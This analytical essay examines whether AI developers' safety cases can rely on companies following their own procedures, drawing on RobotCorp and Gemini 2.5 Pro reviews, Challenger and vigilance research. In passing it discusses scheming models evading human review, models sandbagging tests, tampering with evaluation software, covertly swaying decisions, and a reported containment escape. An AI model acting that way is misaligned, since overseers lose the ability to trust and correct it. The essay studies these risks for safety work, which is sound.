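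The correction matters most when the calculated risk is very low. Ord and colleagues note that it might turn 0.001% into 0.002%, but would only turn 10% into 10.001%. So the developers that claim the smallest risks need the best evidence about their own conduct. In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, the fictional robot maker RobotCorp wants to show that its AI coding agent has less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing unacceptable harm over three months. Suppose there is a 1% chance that managers switch off the code checks to meet a deadline, and a 1% chance of unacceptable harm if they do. With these figures, which are invented here, that scenario alone would carry a 1 in 10,000 chance of unacceptable harm, so RobotCorp could not make its claim.

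Ord and colleagues accept that, in general, doubt about an argument could mean that the true risk is lower than the estimate, but they say that when an estimate is extremely low, almost any alternative is higher. They also say that an argument can allow for errors in one of its parts, even though it can never fully allow for its own unsoundness. So a developer could include in its risk estimate the chance that it ignores its policy. The number would be a rough guess, but leaving it out amounts to assuming it is zero.

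### A one-month promise and a three-month margin

In their misuse case, Clymer and colleagues (2025) use a simulation to check whether their one-month grace period for correcting a dangerous deployment is short enough. Novices start their attempts on random dates spread evenly over the deployment, and each novice's chance of success grows with the time invested. On a chosen day, a universal jailbreak makes the safeguards useless.

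Once the jailbreak appears, the novices progress as fast as someone using an unprotected assistant, and they keep the progress they have already made. Suppose success takes sixteen weeks with safeguards and ten without, and progress is steady. A novice who is eight weeks in when the jailbreak appears is halfway there and needs five more weeks instead of eight. For each day, the program combines the novices' chances of success with the chance that they have persisted that long, and converts the result into a yearly rate of harm. Averaged over many runs, the rate climbs after release, levels off, and climbs again after the jailbreak. With the example settings, it crosses the developer's threshold three months after the jailbreak.

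The three-month margin starts when the jailbreak appears, but the developer's month to respond starts only when it notices the danger. If the jailbreak circulates privately for two months before the red team finds it, the developer has only one month left to keep its one-month promise.

The correction itself will also take longer on some occasions than on others. Suppose correction times follow a lognormal distribution, a skewed curve on which most corrections are fairly quick and a few take very long. Let *T* be the time available, *m* the median correction time and σ the spread. The probability of being late is

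P(late) = 1 − Φ[ln(T/m) / σ]

where Φ is the cumulative distribution of a standard normal variable. The NRC, the American nuclear regulator, describes a method that uses the same formula to estimate how often a control-room crew will fail to respond in time.

If the median correction time is one month and detection is instant, 1.4% of corrections take more than three months at σ = 0.5, and 13.6% do at σ = 1. If the developer needs a month to notice the jailbreak, the figures rise to 8.3% and 24.4%. If it needs two months, half of the corrections take more than three months regardless of σ.

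A median of one month also means that the developer breaks its one-month promise half the time. Most of those delays do no harm here, because the margin is three months. But the safety case only requires the forecast risk to stay below the threshold for one month ahead, so a deployment with a margin of barely over a month would also qualify. Almost half of the corrections would then be late, even with instant detection.

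The spread is hard to estimate without repeated trials. *Estimating the Contributions to Human Error Probability* (2024) warns that a single figure for the time a nuclear crew needs can hide the risk from differences between crews. The method the NRC describes calls for running enough crews through a simulated emergency to estimate both the median and the spread. One successful drill at an AI company would give a single correction time, which is almost no help in estimating σ. Several drills with different staff, including some during a product launch, would be much more informative.

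A more serious weakness of the lognormal curve is that it implies every correction eventually happens. The NRC makes a similar criticism of the nuclear method, which essentially assumes that a crew will reach the right diagnosis given enough time. It also cites a warning that extending the curve to long time frames could be "extremely optimistic". A company's decision to restrict its main product could take weeks, and it might never come. Adding a 10% chance that it never comes raises the 1.4% to 11.3% and the 13.6% to 22.2%. As with the shutdowns, the chance of persistent failure matters more than ordinary variation when that variation is small.

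A late correction leaves the rate of harm above the threshold until somebody fixes the problem. That need not mean a catastrophe, and a week's delay matters far less than a year's. However, the simulation assumes that the jailbreak does not change how many people attempt to cause harm. A widely publicised jailbreak would probably attract more of them, and the risk would then cross the threshold in less than three months.

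### Five steps from alert to action

Even a prompt response takes several people. Suppose a monitor has to raise an alert, a reviewer has to open it and recognise that it is serious, and someone with authority has to hear about it and stop the system. If each of these five steps succeeds 95% of the time and the failures are independent, the whole chain succeeds about 77% of the time (0.95⁵). If each step succeeds 99% of the time, the chain succeeds about 95% of the time. For the chain to reach 99%, each step would have to succeed about 99.8% of the time.

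OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a real chain of this kind for monitoring models during training and testing. The company aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes after its monitoring system flags concerning activity. If the system identifies a likely violation of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. Unless the teams can establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm, they are "expected to pause the activity".

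The useful part of this rule is that staff should pause when they are unsure, so a reviewer's indecision does not prevent a pause. But somebody still has to answer the page and carry out the pause, and the means of stopping the system has to work. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reported that a kill switch failed during an incident at the company in September.

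Two half-hour stages are also too slow for some kinds of harm. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* cites the trading firm Knight Capital, whose faulty code sent more than four million orders to the market within 45 minutes in 2012 and cost the firm over $460 million.

The 77% figure assumes that the five steps fail independently. If they all fail on the same nights and work on every other night, the chain succeeds 95% of the time. If no two steps ever fail on the same night, it succeeds only 75% of the time. A shared cause of failure can therefore help here, because the chain needs every step to work. The shutdown example was different because it involved many chances to respond, and only one had to work.

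Adding a backup person helps less when both people's lapses have shared causes. Suppose two people receive every page and each misses 5% of them. If their lapses are independent, both miss the same page 0.25% of the time. The NRC describes an older nuclear method that grades the dependence between tasks as 0, 0.05, 0.15, 0.5 or 1. These grades play the same role as the share of equipment failures that engineers attribute to a common cause. At 0.5, or "high dependence", both people miss the same page about 2.6% of the time, ten times as often as when their lapses are independent. Two reviewers who work the same shifts and report to the same manager could easily be this dependent.

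The chain also gives a value of *f* for the shutdown example. If a catch leads to a shutdown 77% of the time and failures are independent of each other, the risk rises only from 2.0% to 2.5%. If there is instead a 23% chance that some step never works, for instance because nobody on the night shift has permission to stop the system, the risk is about 24%. The chain's average success rate is the same in both cases, so a developer would need to test the chain repeatedly to tell which case applies.

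### When adherence matters little

If a model is too weak to do serious damage, the developer's response hardly matters. Clymer and colleagues (2024) define an inability argument as one that would hold even if the developer removed every restriction and published the model's weights. Suppose each attempt had a one-in-a-billion chance of success. A million attempts with no response would then carry a risk of about 0.1%, and a 10% chance that the developer is negligent would contribute only 0.01%. The conclusion depends almost entirely on the evidence about the model, so a reader can reasonably spend little time on the developer's habits.

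Some arguments about inability don't meet this definition. Google DeepMind's 2025 safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro relies partly on the company's ordinary oversight. That part is closer to what Clymer and colleagues call a control argument, which depends on restrictions the developer imposes. If staff stopped checking the model's work, the model would need less skill to cause harm, and the same test results would support a weaker conclusion.

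A developer can also make the premise less important by blocking an action until somebody approves it. In the RobotCorp case, a known weakness of the plan to shut down a scheming agent is that harmful code could reach a product before anyone acts. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* answers that the agent's code cannot enter the product until it has passed the checks, so a slow reviewer delays the product rather than the response to a danger. RobotCorp still has to keep the checks switched on and act quickly when a problem is found only after the code has gone in. It plans to test its response by triggering a real alarm and timing the shutdown, but its safety case lists the result as evidence "to be gathered".

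## What have reviewers objected to, and why do the sketches leave the premise unargued?

*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, published in April 2026, criticizes Google DeepMind's 2025 safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro in detail, and much of the criticism concerns the company rather than the model. Six outside reviewers each worked on it about one day a week for three months. They used the Assurance 2.0 method, and Robin Bloomfield, one of the paper's authors, co-wrote that method's manifesto.

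The reviewers worked mostly from published documents, though Google DeepMind clarified its main claim before they started and had a chance to comment on a draft near the end. Anything they report as missing may therefore still exist inside the company. They also couldn't tell whether Google DeepMind had used the safety case to make a release decision or had published it as research. They judged it by the stricter standard for a release decision, and they accept that the gaps reflect the state of the field and aren't unique to Google DeepMind.

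Following the safety engineer Nancy Leveson, they set out to show that the system was *not* safe, to offset the bias of people who write a safety case for their own product. They wrote three counter-cases, which are structured arguments that a safety case hasn't justified its conclusion and don't need to show that harm will happen. In one, they criticize Google DeepMind's tests, partly because a model might deliberately underperform on them. The other two are about the developer.

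### Five objections to relying on ordinary oversight

Google DeepMind argues that a scheming model would need to be as stealthy as a top human to get past the kind of oversight that restrains the company's staff. The reviewers doubted this on their first reading, noting that a model doesn't need stealth if nobody monitors it effectively.

They begin their counter-case by objecting that the safety case describes oversight only in the abstract. It doesn't specify who reviews the model's work, who can approve it, how quickly someone would intervene, how a warning would reach senior staff or how anyone would switch the model off. It also leaves unclear whether "internal deployment" means Google DeepMind or the whole of Google, which has about 185,000 employees. Without these details, an outsider has no procedure to compare staff conduct with.

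The reviewers also object that Google DeepMind asserts, but doesn't demonstrate, that ordinary oversight prevents people from causing severe harm. They offer three counterexamples from other companies.

Another objection is that AI is harder to oversee than an employee. It works faster and produces more than people can review, and many copies with the same weights may fail in the same way at once. Google DeepMind itself noted that a model with superhuman coding ability could get past human reviewers without much stealth, because they wouldn't understand its code.

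Reviewers object that oversight will probably be weaker in practice than on paper, which is their objection most relevant to procedural adherence. Companies save money and time by reviewing less. Staff come to trust a system that has behaved well, and teams may give it broader permissions so that it can work faster. Google DeepMind had listed the economic motive among its own defeaters but hadn't resolved it. The reviewers' forecast is based on incentives and is plausible, but they don't support it with records of how any AI company's reviews changed over time.

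Finally, people who carry out their reviews still make predictable mistakes, which a log of on-time approvals wouldn't reveal. They defer to the machine, get tired of alerts, rush, or misunderstand what the system can access. In one of Google DeepMind's tests, models swayed people's decisions 35% to 56% of the time without detection. Habli and colleagues add that in some organisations staff don't feel safe disagreeing with an AI system's decision, which makes their oversight less effective.

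The reviewers also warn that if AI helps write the monitors, tests and logging systems that a company later uses to oversee AI, a fault in one model could weaken the checks on the next. They think this could happen without any scheming, if an organisation gradually comes to rely too much on AI.

### Do the counterexamples fit?

The best known of the three counterexamples is the CrowdStrike outage of July 2024, when a faulty update to the company's security software crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. Estimated losses in the UK alone were at least $2 billion. The other two are trading losses at Knight Capital in 2012 and at the French bank Société Générale in 2008. Société Générale lost about €4.9 billion on unauthorised positions that one trader, Jérôme Kerviel, had hidden behind fictitious trades.

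Not all three of these incidents count as severe harm. Google DeepMind's safety case doesn't define the term, so the reviewers chose their own thresholds, which included losses above $1 billion from a single incident. Knight Capital's loss was less than half that. In a separate paper, Google DeepMind described severe harm as incidents that "significantly harm humanity", and none of the three clearly meets that description.

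Two of the three were also accidents, whereas Google DeepMind's argument is about people who intend to cause harm. If one accepts the reviewers' definition, CrowdStrike refutes the literal claim that people under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm, but it is weaker evidence about saboteurs. Still, a check that misses an honest mistake would probably also miss sabotage that looks like one, and a scheming model could exploit this. Société Générale is a better match because Kerviel hid what he was doing. It suggests that a determined employee with ordinary skills can get past a large company's controls for months.

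None of this settles whether organisations follow their own procedures. The reviewers attribute the CrowdStrike and Knight Capital incidents to "the failure of ordinary controls", which could mean that staff skipped a control or that the control was inadequate. CrowdStrike's faulty update had passed the company's automated check. Knight Capital had no written procedure requiring a second technician to check the deployment, according to the US Securities and Exchange Commission. In both cases the main problem seems to have been a poor procedure. The Société Générale case is better evidence about vigilance and escalation, since the bank's control staff questioned Kerviel's trades many times and accepted his explanations.

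The counterexamples weaken Google DeepMind's premise that ordinary oversight is good enough, but they provide much less evidence about whether a company would break a sound rule because following it was expensive.

### Product evidence on its own

In the other counter-case about the developer, the reviewers argue that tests of a model cannot justify deploying it if it could cause severe harm. They describe four ways a safety case based only on such tests could fail, and consider any one enough to undermine the case.

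One is poor configuration management, which means losing track of which version of the system the evidence applies to. Developers keep updating their models between major releases, so a test of one version supports claims about the next only if somebody controls the changes and repeats the tests. CrowdStrike is a much better example here than in the argument about oversight, because its software worked until an update broke it.

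Another is a flaw in the evaluation infrastructure (the software that runs the tests and records the results) that could make a dangerous model look safe. A model that writes code inside the company might also be able to tamper with this software, so the reviewers want independent verification that the results are real.

These two problems are partly technical. For instance, a developer could record which version it tested and block the release of any other. The remaining two are about the organisation.

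The reviewers argue that no test of a model can show that the company will maintain its oversight, respond to new threats or resist the economic incentive to weaken its controls. They look for defined escalation routes and people with the authority to veto a decision. They found no commitments or governance structures in the safety case to counter the economic incentive, which Google DeepMind had itself identified.

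On safety culture and competency, the reviewers want evidence that safety staff are qualified, that people can report problems without being blamed, that the company learns from incidents and that it puts safety ahead of delivery. They cite Google DeepMind's remarks that its human baselines "should be taken with a pinch of salt" and that some thresholds are "somewhat arbitrary" as a sign that this is missing. They think a proper competency process would have caught these weaknesses before anyone used the results as evidence. That may be so, but staff who publish the flaws in their own tests also show the kind of openness the reviewers want.

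The reviewers rely heavily on precedent. Aviation, nuclear power, car manufacturing and medical devices all require more than product testing, and the reviewers expect the same of AI. These precedents are a good reason to think that organisational evidence is necessary, but they don't establish how much is enough or how well it predicts what managers will do under pressure.

### The critics' own example has the same gap

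In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) of the University of York draw on safety engineering and law to criticise frontier AI safety cases as a group. They think a safety case should follow a system from early design until it goes out of use, whereas safety cases in the frontier AI literature mostly rest on the developer having tested a finished model and found no problems. They compare this with aerospace, where the argument for safety rests on engineers' careful decisions throughout development as well as on planes not crashing during tests.

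In the cyberattack template by Goemans and colleagues, claim C2.2, on novel attacks, rests on the developer's monitoring and protocols. One of the criticisms by Feakins and colleagues is that the template supports this claim directly with evidence, with no argument in between. They treat this as a misuse of the notation, but it matters here because the missing argument would have to explain why a company that has an emergency protocol will use it.

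Feakins and colleagues also criticise *Safety Cases: A scalable approach to Frontier AI safety* (Hilton, Buhl and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). They say the paper implies that arguments about organisational and training culture are relevant only for "low-capability systems". They reply that the more capable a system is, the more likely it is to need a safe organisation around it.

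The word "imply" makes the charge an interpretation, and they support it by quoting only the phrase "low-capability systems". Other AISI publications don't fit the charge well. In *Safety cases at AISI*, a 2024 plan for research on models more advanced than any that then existed, AISI expected safety cases to include evidence about the "organisation within the AI company". AISI's *Safety case template for ‘inability’ arguments* is more ambiguous. It mentions safety culture and staff training as part of a full case for a *current* system, then discusses what more capable systems will need, with safeguards against misuse as the example. This could suggest that culture matters less as models improve, although AISI doesn't write that. So the charge probably misdescribes the institute's general position, even if the wording of the 2025 paper invites it.

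Feakins and colleagues are right about the substance, though, because the developer's habits matter most when only its safeguards keep a dangerous model from causing harm.

Surprisingly, then, their own worked example doesn't seem to include the organisation. Its top-level claim is that a frontier AI system does not lead to catastrophic impact. They divide this claim into two hazards: a model helping someone to make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and deceptive alignment, in which a model only appears to share its developers' aims. They then argue for controls during development, at deployment and afterwards, citing published AI safety research. They describe no branch of the argument that would show the developer keeps these controls working.

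Elsewhere, the paper does mention a "risk owner", the person who decides whether to accept the remaining risk or spend more on reducing it. This is an organisational role, and a safety case could examine who holds it and what that person stands to lose by delaying a release. But in the paper's short illustration of how to reduce the risk from weapons-related knowledge, every measure is a change to the model's training. The paper does present this example as a basic one, intended to be built on, and the sketches are presented the same way.

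Attempts to catalogue the parts of a safety case have the same gap. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* lists seven families of evidence: empirical, mechanistic, comparative, expert-driven, formal methods, operational or field data, and model-based. A developer could classify its alert response times as operational data, but evidence about how it pays its executives doesn't obviously fit any of the seven.

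### A proposal from 2024

The idea of using organisational evidence isn't new. Wasil, Clymer and colleagues (2024) proposed in *Affirmative safety* that developers of high-risk AI should have to show regulators that their activities keep risks below set thresholds. Besides technical evidence, they suggested operational evidence on information security, safety culture and emergency response.

Wasil and colleagues borrow their approach to safety culture from the International Atomic Energy Agency, which assesses nuclear facilities using site visits, staff interviews and surveys, and the operating organisation's record of past decisions. They suggest that an AI developer might have to get a high enough score from independent assessors. They also want emergency plans that alert government officials as well as the company's leaders, and they mention "kill switches" that would let a government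 stop a dangerous experiment. These switches would make safety depend less on the developer's willingness to act, although somebody in the company might still have to raise the alarm.

Joshua Clymer and David Krueger co-wrote both *Affirmative safety* and *Safety Cases*, the framework from the same year whose risk estimate relies on a developer's response policy. Clymer was also the lead author of the 2025 misuse case, which supports its one-month promise only with the developer's own policies. So at least some of the people who left the premise unargued had already thought about how to argue for it. *Affirmative safety* covers operational practices in one short section because, as Wasil and colleagues write, it focuses on the technical components.

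Their proposal also shows why organisational evidence is difficult to use. They give an illustrative threshold of 1 in 100,000 for several severe risks. Suppose a developer has a good emergency plan, but ignoring it would raise the risk of catastrophe to 1% (an invented figure). The risk would stay below the threshold only if the chance of the developer ignoring the plan were less than 1 in 1,000. Interviews and surveys might reveal serious problems at a company, but it's hard to see how they could distinguish a 1 in 1,000 chance from 1 in 50.

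### Explanations for the gap

The writers' own explanation is that a sketch covers only part of a safety case. AISI calls its cyberattack template a proof of concept that focuses on "a subset of relevant safety arguments". It adds that a full case might also argue that the organisation has an appropriate safety culture and staff with the right knowledge and training. Buhl and colleagues describe sketching as technical research that helps find the gaps others must fill before anyone can write a compelling safety case.

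This is reasonable, and it probably explains most of the omission. It is a weaker justification for sketches that include promises about the developer's conduct. If a sketch covers only technical safeguards, its writers can leave out the organisation and say so. But the one-month promise in the misuse case and the shutdown in the cyberattack template are claims about the organisation, so they need organisational evidence even in a sketch with a narrow scope.

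A related explanation is that most sketches describe a hypothetical developer. AISI acknowledges that detailed sketches for future models require "significant guessing", and one could infer that guessing how such a developer's managers would behave seemed pointless.

That inference is not very convincing, because the writers invent plenty of other details. The misuse case has a well-funded imaginary red team, and its writers could also have imagined executives whose pay doesn't fall when they withdraw a product. Google DeepMind's safety case also has the same gap, even though the company is real.

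Confidentiality may explain some of what real companies leave out. The external reviewers accept that developers may need to restrict details of their infrastructure, monitors, security settings and test materials. But a company could reveal who has the authority to halt a deployment, or how quickly staff answered last year's alerts, without helping an attacker much. Confidentiality also can't explain a gap in a template, which could include a blank for the developer to fill in privately.

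A better explanation is that the premise is hard to test, although this too is an inference. A developer can run a capability test thousands of times, but it rarely has to decide whether to withdraw its main product. Researchers who want to make progress will tend to choose the question they can test.

The writers' backgrounds may also be part of the reason. When AISI announced its work on safety cases, it started by hiring machine-learning scientists and planned to build up capacity in "other sociotechnical aspects". A later post by Buhl and colleagues at the institute lists open problems such as how to choose a notation, how to quantify confidence and whether models might deliberately underperform on tests. None of its examples is about whether the developer will do what it says. But expertise in machine learning can't be the whole explanation, because the York team has a very different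 background and its worked example has much the same gap.

### Would companies write such a case at all?

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, has argued that if very capable AI arrives soon, AI companies are unlikely to produce high-assurance safety cases, meaning cases strong enough to justify confidence that the risk is very low. If he is right, companies might never use a better template for organisational evidence.

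Greenblatt also doubts the value of safety cases that aim for a less demanding standard. *Should the AI safety community prioritize safety cases* quotes his view that their effects on company behaviour are "relatively small", especially at less responsible companies. He worries that asking researchers to write a safety case encourages them to look for reasons why a model is safe. Feakins and colleagues report that he would rather have developers focus on collecting evidence, and reply that in established practice a safety case is meant to gather evidence about risk throughout development.

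The premise about developers remains just as important under Greenblatt's argument, which predicts that they won't do expensive safety work when they are in a hurry. Anyone who accepts this prediction should also doubt that the same companies would withdraw a profitable product within a month. Replacing safety cases with risk reports wouldn't avoid the problem, because a risk estimate still depends on what the company would do after an alert.

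### How far the omission is defensible

The best defence of the sketches is that it made sense to work on capability tests first, given the models that existed when researchers began writing them. In 2024 AISI argued that existing models lacked the capabilities needed for certain severe risks, such as an irreversible loss of human control, so arguments based on capability tests were enough.

A second part of the defence is that arguments about the organisation belong in a different document. Buhl and colleagues at AISI distinguish a developer's safety framework, which sets policies for the whole organisation, from a safety case, which analyses a particular system. A company with ten models could argue once that its staff follow procedures and refer to that argument in each safety case, rather than repeat it ten times.

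Sketches can also be useful without being complete. In *Should the AI safety community prioritize safety cases*, Clymer expects most of their value to come from "improving the clarity of researchers' thinking". His example is a problem that is too rare to show up in tests but common enough to occur once many people use the model. Researchers can learn that such problems are possible from a sketch that leaves out management.

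This defence works for a true inability argument, and for a research exercise that states its assumptions about the developer. It weakens as models become more capable. AISI writes that confidence in an inability argument should fall as test results approach the thresholds for danger, and that developers will then need other arguments, such as ones about safeguards. People have to maintain those safeguards and respond when they fail. By 2026, Anthropic's risk reports on its real models were already relying on monitoring and security.

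The division between frameworks and safety cases can also leave the premise unargued, because a safety case may refer to a framework that only repeats the company's promises. The defence would be much stronger if developers published a separate case that they will follow their own procedures, which the other documents could cite.

Research exercises are also hard to separate from real decisions. Google DeepMind's public model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro cites the safety case, but the external reviewers couldn't establish whether the company had relied on it when deciding to deploy the model.

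## Why do capable organisations stop following their own procedures?

Jens Rasmussen studied industrial accidents for several decades at Denmark's Risø National Laboratory, and came to see skipped procedures as a normal result of people trying to do their jobs cheaply and well. In *Risk management in a dynamic society* (1997), he describes the possible ways of doing a job as a space with three boundaries. Crossing the first bankrupts the company, crossing the second gives staff more work than they will accept, and crossing the third makes the work unsafe.

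Managers ask for lower costs, which moves the work away from the first boundary, and staff look for easier ways to do the job, which moves it away from the second. Both movements tend to bring it closer to the third. Conditions change from day to day, so people constantly try small variations, and the ones that save money or effort are likely to become habits.

Having several layers of protection makes this drift harder to notice, because skipping one layer usually has no visible effect. For example, a reviewer at an AI company might start skimming alerts because an automatic filter blocks most harmful answers, while the filter team loosens the filter because a person reviews whatever gets through. Each decision would be reasonable if the other layer worked as the manual describes.

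Rasmussen finds this pattern in the 1987 capsizing of a ferry at Zeebrugge. People in different parts of the shipping company had made separate decisions about cargo, passenger numbers, schedules and crew working patterns, and none of them could see how the decisions combined. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) recommends multiple layers of defence for AI developers. This is sensible, but a safety case that relies on several layers needs separate evidence that each one still works.

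People often have good reasons to depart from a written procedure, as did the intensive care nurses whom Habli and colleagues describe. Rasmussen argues that practically nobody follows rules to the letter, even in nuclear plants, and that civil servants can go on strike by doing exactly what their rules say. So after almost any accident, an investigator can find somebody who broke a rule, and the same person may have broken it on hundreds of days when nothing went wrong.

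The evidence for drift comes mostly from disasters. Rasmussen cites court reports on Bhopal, Flixborough, Zeebrugge and Chernobyl, but such reports would not include an organisation that drifted and then corrected itself. His account also gives no rate of drift. A computer simulation in *Modeling Rasmussen’s Dynamic Modeling Problem* reproduces drift, which shows that the theory is coherent but not how often real organisations drift.

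Rasmussen argues that a wider safety margin may not help much, because people adapt to it and use it up. In the misuse case by Clymer and colleagues, a developer that learns it has three months before the risk crosses the threshold might start treating a two-month response as acceptable. Safety campaigns, in Rasmussen's view, work only while they counter the pressure to economise. He prefers to make the boundary visible to the people working near it, and the misuse case partly does this by having the developer keep updating its risk forecast.

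### What NASA accepted before Challenger

On 28 January 1986 the space shuttle Challenger broke up 73 seconds after launch, and all seven crew members died. Hot gas had escaped through a joint in one of the booster rockets, where two rubber O-rings were supposed to seal the gap. NASA and Morton Thiokol, which built the boosters, had known for years that gas was damaging the rings.

NASA had an elaborate procedure for deciding whether a shuttle was ready. Contractors certified their parts in writing, project managers reviewed the certificates, and the programme manager reviewed them again. A top-level review followed about two weeks before launch, and a management team met the day before launch to deal with anything new. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident found that NASA had followed these steps for Challenger, but that crucial concerns never reached the top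 two levels.

The original design allowed for no damage to the rings at all. The Presidential Commission traced how that standard changed:

| Flight | What engineers found | What NASA did |
|---|---|---|
| November 1981 | Gas had eroded a primary ring by 0.053 inches | Left the damage out of the next flight's top-level review |
| February 1984 | Erosion in two joints | Accepted it, because the predicted maximum was 0.090 inches and a ring had sealed in a test with 0.095 inches missing |
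| January 1985 | Soot had passed several primary rings after a launch at 53°F, the coldest so far | Accepted the risk for later flights |
| April 1985 | A primary ring had eroded by 0.171 inches and never sealed, and its backup was damaged too | Imposed a launch constraint, then waived it for each later flight |

Engineers supported these decisions with calculations and tests, though the margin in the 1984 analysis was only about 5%. The damage in 1985 exceeded the predicted maximum. NASA and Thiokol blamed the leak test run before each flight, because putty in the joint could hide a bad ring at low pressure. They raised the test pressure for that type of joint, as they had already done for others.

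But the higher pressure blew holes in the putty, and hot gas could reach the rings through them. In the joints between the booster's main segments, engineers had found damage on only one of the first nine flights. After NASA raised the test pressure there to 200 pounds per square inch, they found it on more than half of flights. Both organisations knew of this side effect but kept the higher pressure because they wanted to be sure the joint passed the test. Technicians who followed the procedure perfectly could therefore make the damage more likely.

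Higher levels of management also received less information. In February 1985 a project-level review received an 18-page analysis that warned about cold weather, but the top-level review received a single page that did not mention temperature. NASA's two highest levels of management apparently never learned of the launch constraint.

In December 1985 Thiokol asked to close the O-ring problem in the tracking system, although nobody had fixed it. Brian Russell, a Thiokol engineer, told the Commission he had requested the closure "because I was asked to do it". Five days before the launch, an entry in the system marked the problem as closed. NASA managers later called the entry an error, but because of it the launch constraint did not come up in Challenger's review.

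### How the objection was handled

On the afternoon before the launch, Thiokol's engineers learned that the night would be unusually cold. In a teleconference that evening, they recommended against launching with the rings below 53°F, the lowest temperature on any previous flight. George Hardy, a senior NASA engineer, said he was appalled by the recommendation but would not launch against the contractor's advice. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the booster project for NASA, disputed the engineers' reasoning.

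Thiokol asked for five minutes to talk privately and took about thirty. Two engineers, Roger Boisjoly and Arnold Thompson, argued against the launch until they saw they weren't persuading anyone. A senior vice president then asked the head of engineering, Robert Lund, to put on his "management hat", and four managers made the final decision. Thiokol returned to the call and recommended launching, and nobody spoke when a NASA manager asked whether anyone disagreed.

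Lund later explained that Thiokol usually had to show NASA that it was ready to fly. That evening, he said, "We had to prove to them that we weren't ready". This reversed the burden of proof, which in a safety case is supposed to rest on whoever wants to go ahead. The engineers had too little data to prove that the joint would fail, so the weakness of their evidence counted in favour of the launch.

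Before the Challenger launch, managers compared the temperatures only of flights with damaged O-rings, and saw no pattern. When the Presidential Commission included the undamaged flights, it found damage on all four flights at 63°F or below and only three incidents in twenty flights at 66°F or above. The rings were at 31°F when Challenger took off. An AI developer that examines only its confirmed incidents could make the same mistake and miss, for example, that they cluster in weeks when the review team is short-staffed.

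The objection did not reach the people who could have acted on it. Stanley Reinartz, the NASA manager above Mulloy, told the Presidential Commission that he had decided not to pass it up. Late that night he and Mulloy telephoned the programme manager about bad weather where ships would recover the boosters, but did not mention the O-rings. Mulloy considered the matter resolved at his level because it broke no formal launch criterion. The launch director later said that he would not have launched if he had known about the objection.

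### Did anyone break the rules?

The Commission was troubled by managers' tendency to handle serious problems internally instead of reporting them, and concluded that Thiokol had reversed its position to accommodate a major customer. It also adopted the physicist Richard Feynman's comparison of the decision-making to Russian roulette, because each safe flight became a reason to lower the standard for the next.

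The sociologist Diane Vaughan began with a similar view and was looking for a case of organisational misconduct. In *Theorizing disaster* (2004), she describes how the archives changed her mind. She drew on more than 122,000 pages of NASA documents and transcripts of 160 interviews by government investigators, and found that several apparent violations had followed NASA's rules. A launch constraint required an extra review, and a waiver was the signed record that the review had justified an exception. Engineers used the phrase "acceptable risk" for parts throughout the shuttle because NASA required them to judge whatever risk remained.

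Vaughan calls the process the normalisation of deviance. Engineers found damage and treated it as a possible danger. They then analysed it, decided it was acceptable and flew again. When the flight succeeded, their decision became a precedent, so similar damage needed less explanation the next time. Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* adds that engineers could not observe the O-rings during a flight, so each safe return seemed to confirm that their latest fix had worked.

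In Vaughan's account, budget and schedule pressure made these compromises feel normal, and NASA's upward reporting hid how serious the problem had become. The engineers who opposed the launch had written earlier analyses accepting the erosion. Vaughan also notes that only seven of the fifteen working engineers on the teleconference testified in public, all of them opponents of the launch, which made the dispute look more like engineers against managers than it was.

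Vaughan's argument is convincing about the waivers but less so about escalation. The Commission found that NASA required launch constraints to be reported to the programme level, but this did not happen. Arnold Aldrich, the programme manager, testified that some discussions of the joint had bypassed his office, contrary to the documented reporting channels. Boisjoly objected to her draft for a different reason, telling her, "You make us sound like puppets." He had a point, since Reinartz could have chosen to make another telephone call.

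If Vaughan is even partly right, a developer's standard can loosen without anyone rewriting the rule. Suppose a developer has promised to restrict its product if the risk becomes unacceptable. The first jailbreak turns out to be harmless, so the team classifies the next similar one as acceptable, and after a year it accepts jailbreaks that would once have triggered the restriction. An auditor would find a signed review for each decision, but would have to compare this year's decisions with the original standard, rather than with last year's decisions, to catch the change.

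NASA's record also shows that past caution is limited evidence of future caution. It had delayed the Challenger launch three times and the previous shuttle flight seven times, and the engineers who opposed the launch had once started a two-month delay themselves. NASA could stop a launch, but it went ahead with this one despite a hazard it had got used to. In 2003 it lost another shuttle, Columbia, after foam insulation struck the wing, and according to Columbia Magazine the investigators' findings were similar to those on Challenger.

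### Attention and rare events

Vigilance can fail even without commercial pressure or a bad rule. During the Second World War, the psychologist Norman Mackworth studied why British radar operators missed submarines late in their watch. In his best-known experiment, published in 1948, people sat alone for two hours watching a pointer move around a blank clock face, one step per second. They had to press a key whenever it jumped two steps at once, which happened twelve times each half hour. They missed about 16% of the jumps in the first half hour and more than a quarter in each later one. Alternating half-hour watches with half-hour rests largely prevented the decline.

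A different problem is that people miss more targets when targets are rare. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, asked volunteers to look for tools in cluttered images resembling airport X-rays. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, 16% when a tenth did and 30% when one in a hundred did. Later work by Wolfe's group found that people could still see rare targets but had become less willing to report one. The group also found the effect in newly trained airport screeners.

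The result about rare targets probably applies to AI alerts better than Mackworth's does. A reviewer who opens tickets at their own pace isn't waiting for a brief signal that disappears, so Mackworth's percentages are only an analogy. Tiredness surely matters in both jobs, though. Like the people searching for rare targets, the reviewer must decide repeatedly whether a case is serious, and usually it isn't. If a monitor flags 1,000 conversations a day and one is serious, that is a tenth of the lowest rate in the rare-target experiment. Reading a conversation differs from searching a picture, so the 30% should not go into a safety case as an estimate.

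Tests with planted violations can overstate how well reviewers perform in an ordinary week. If a developer plants 200 fake violations in a week that would normally contain two real ones, reviewers see far more serious cases than usual and will probably catch a larger share of them. Airport security partly avoids this problem by inserting fictional threats into X-ray images all year round. An AI developer could do the same, which would measure vigilance and help to maintain it.

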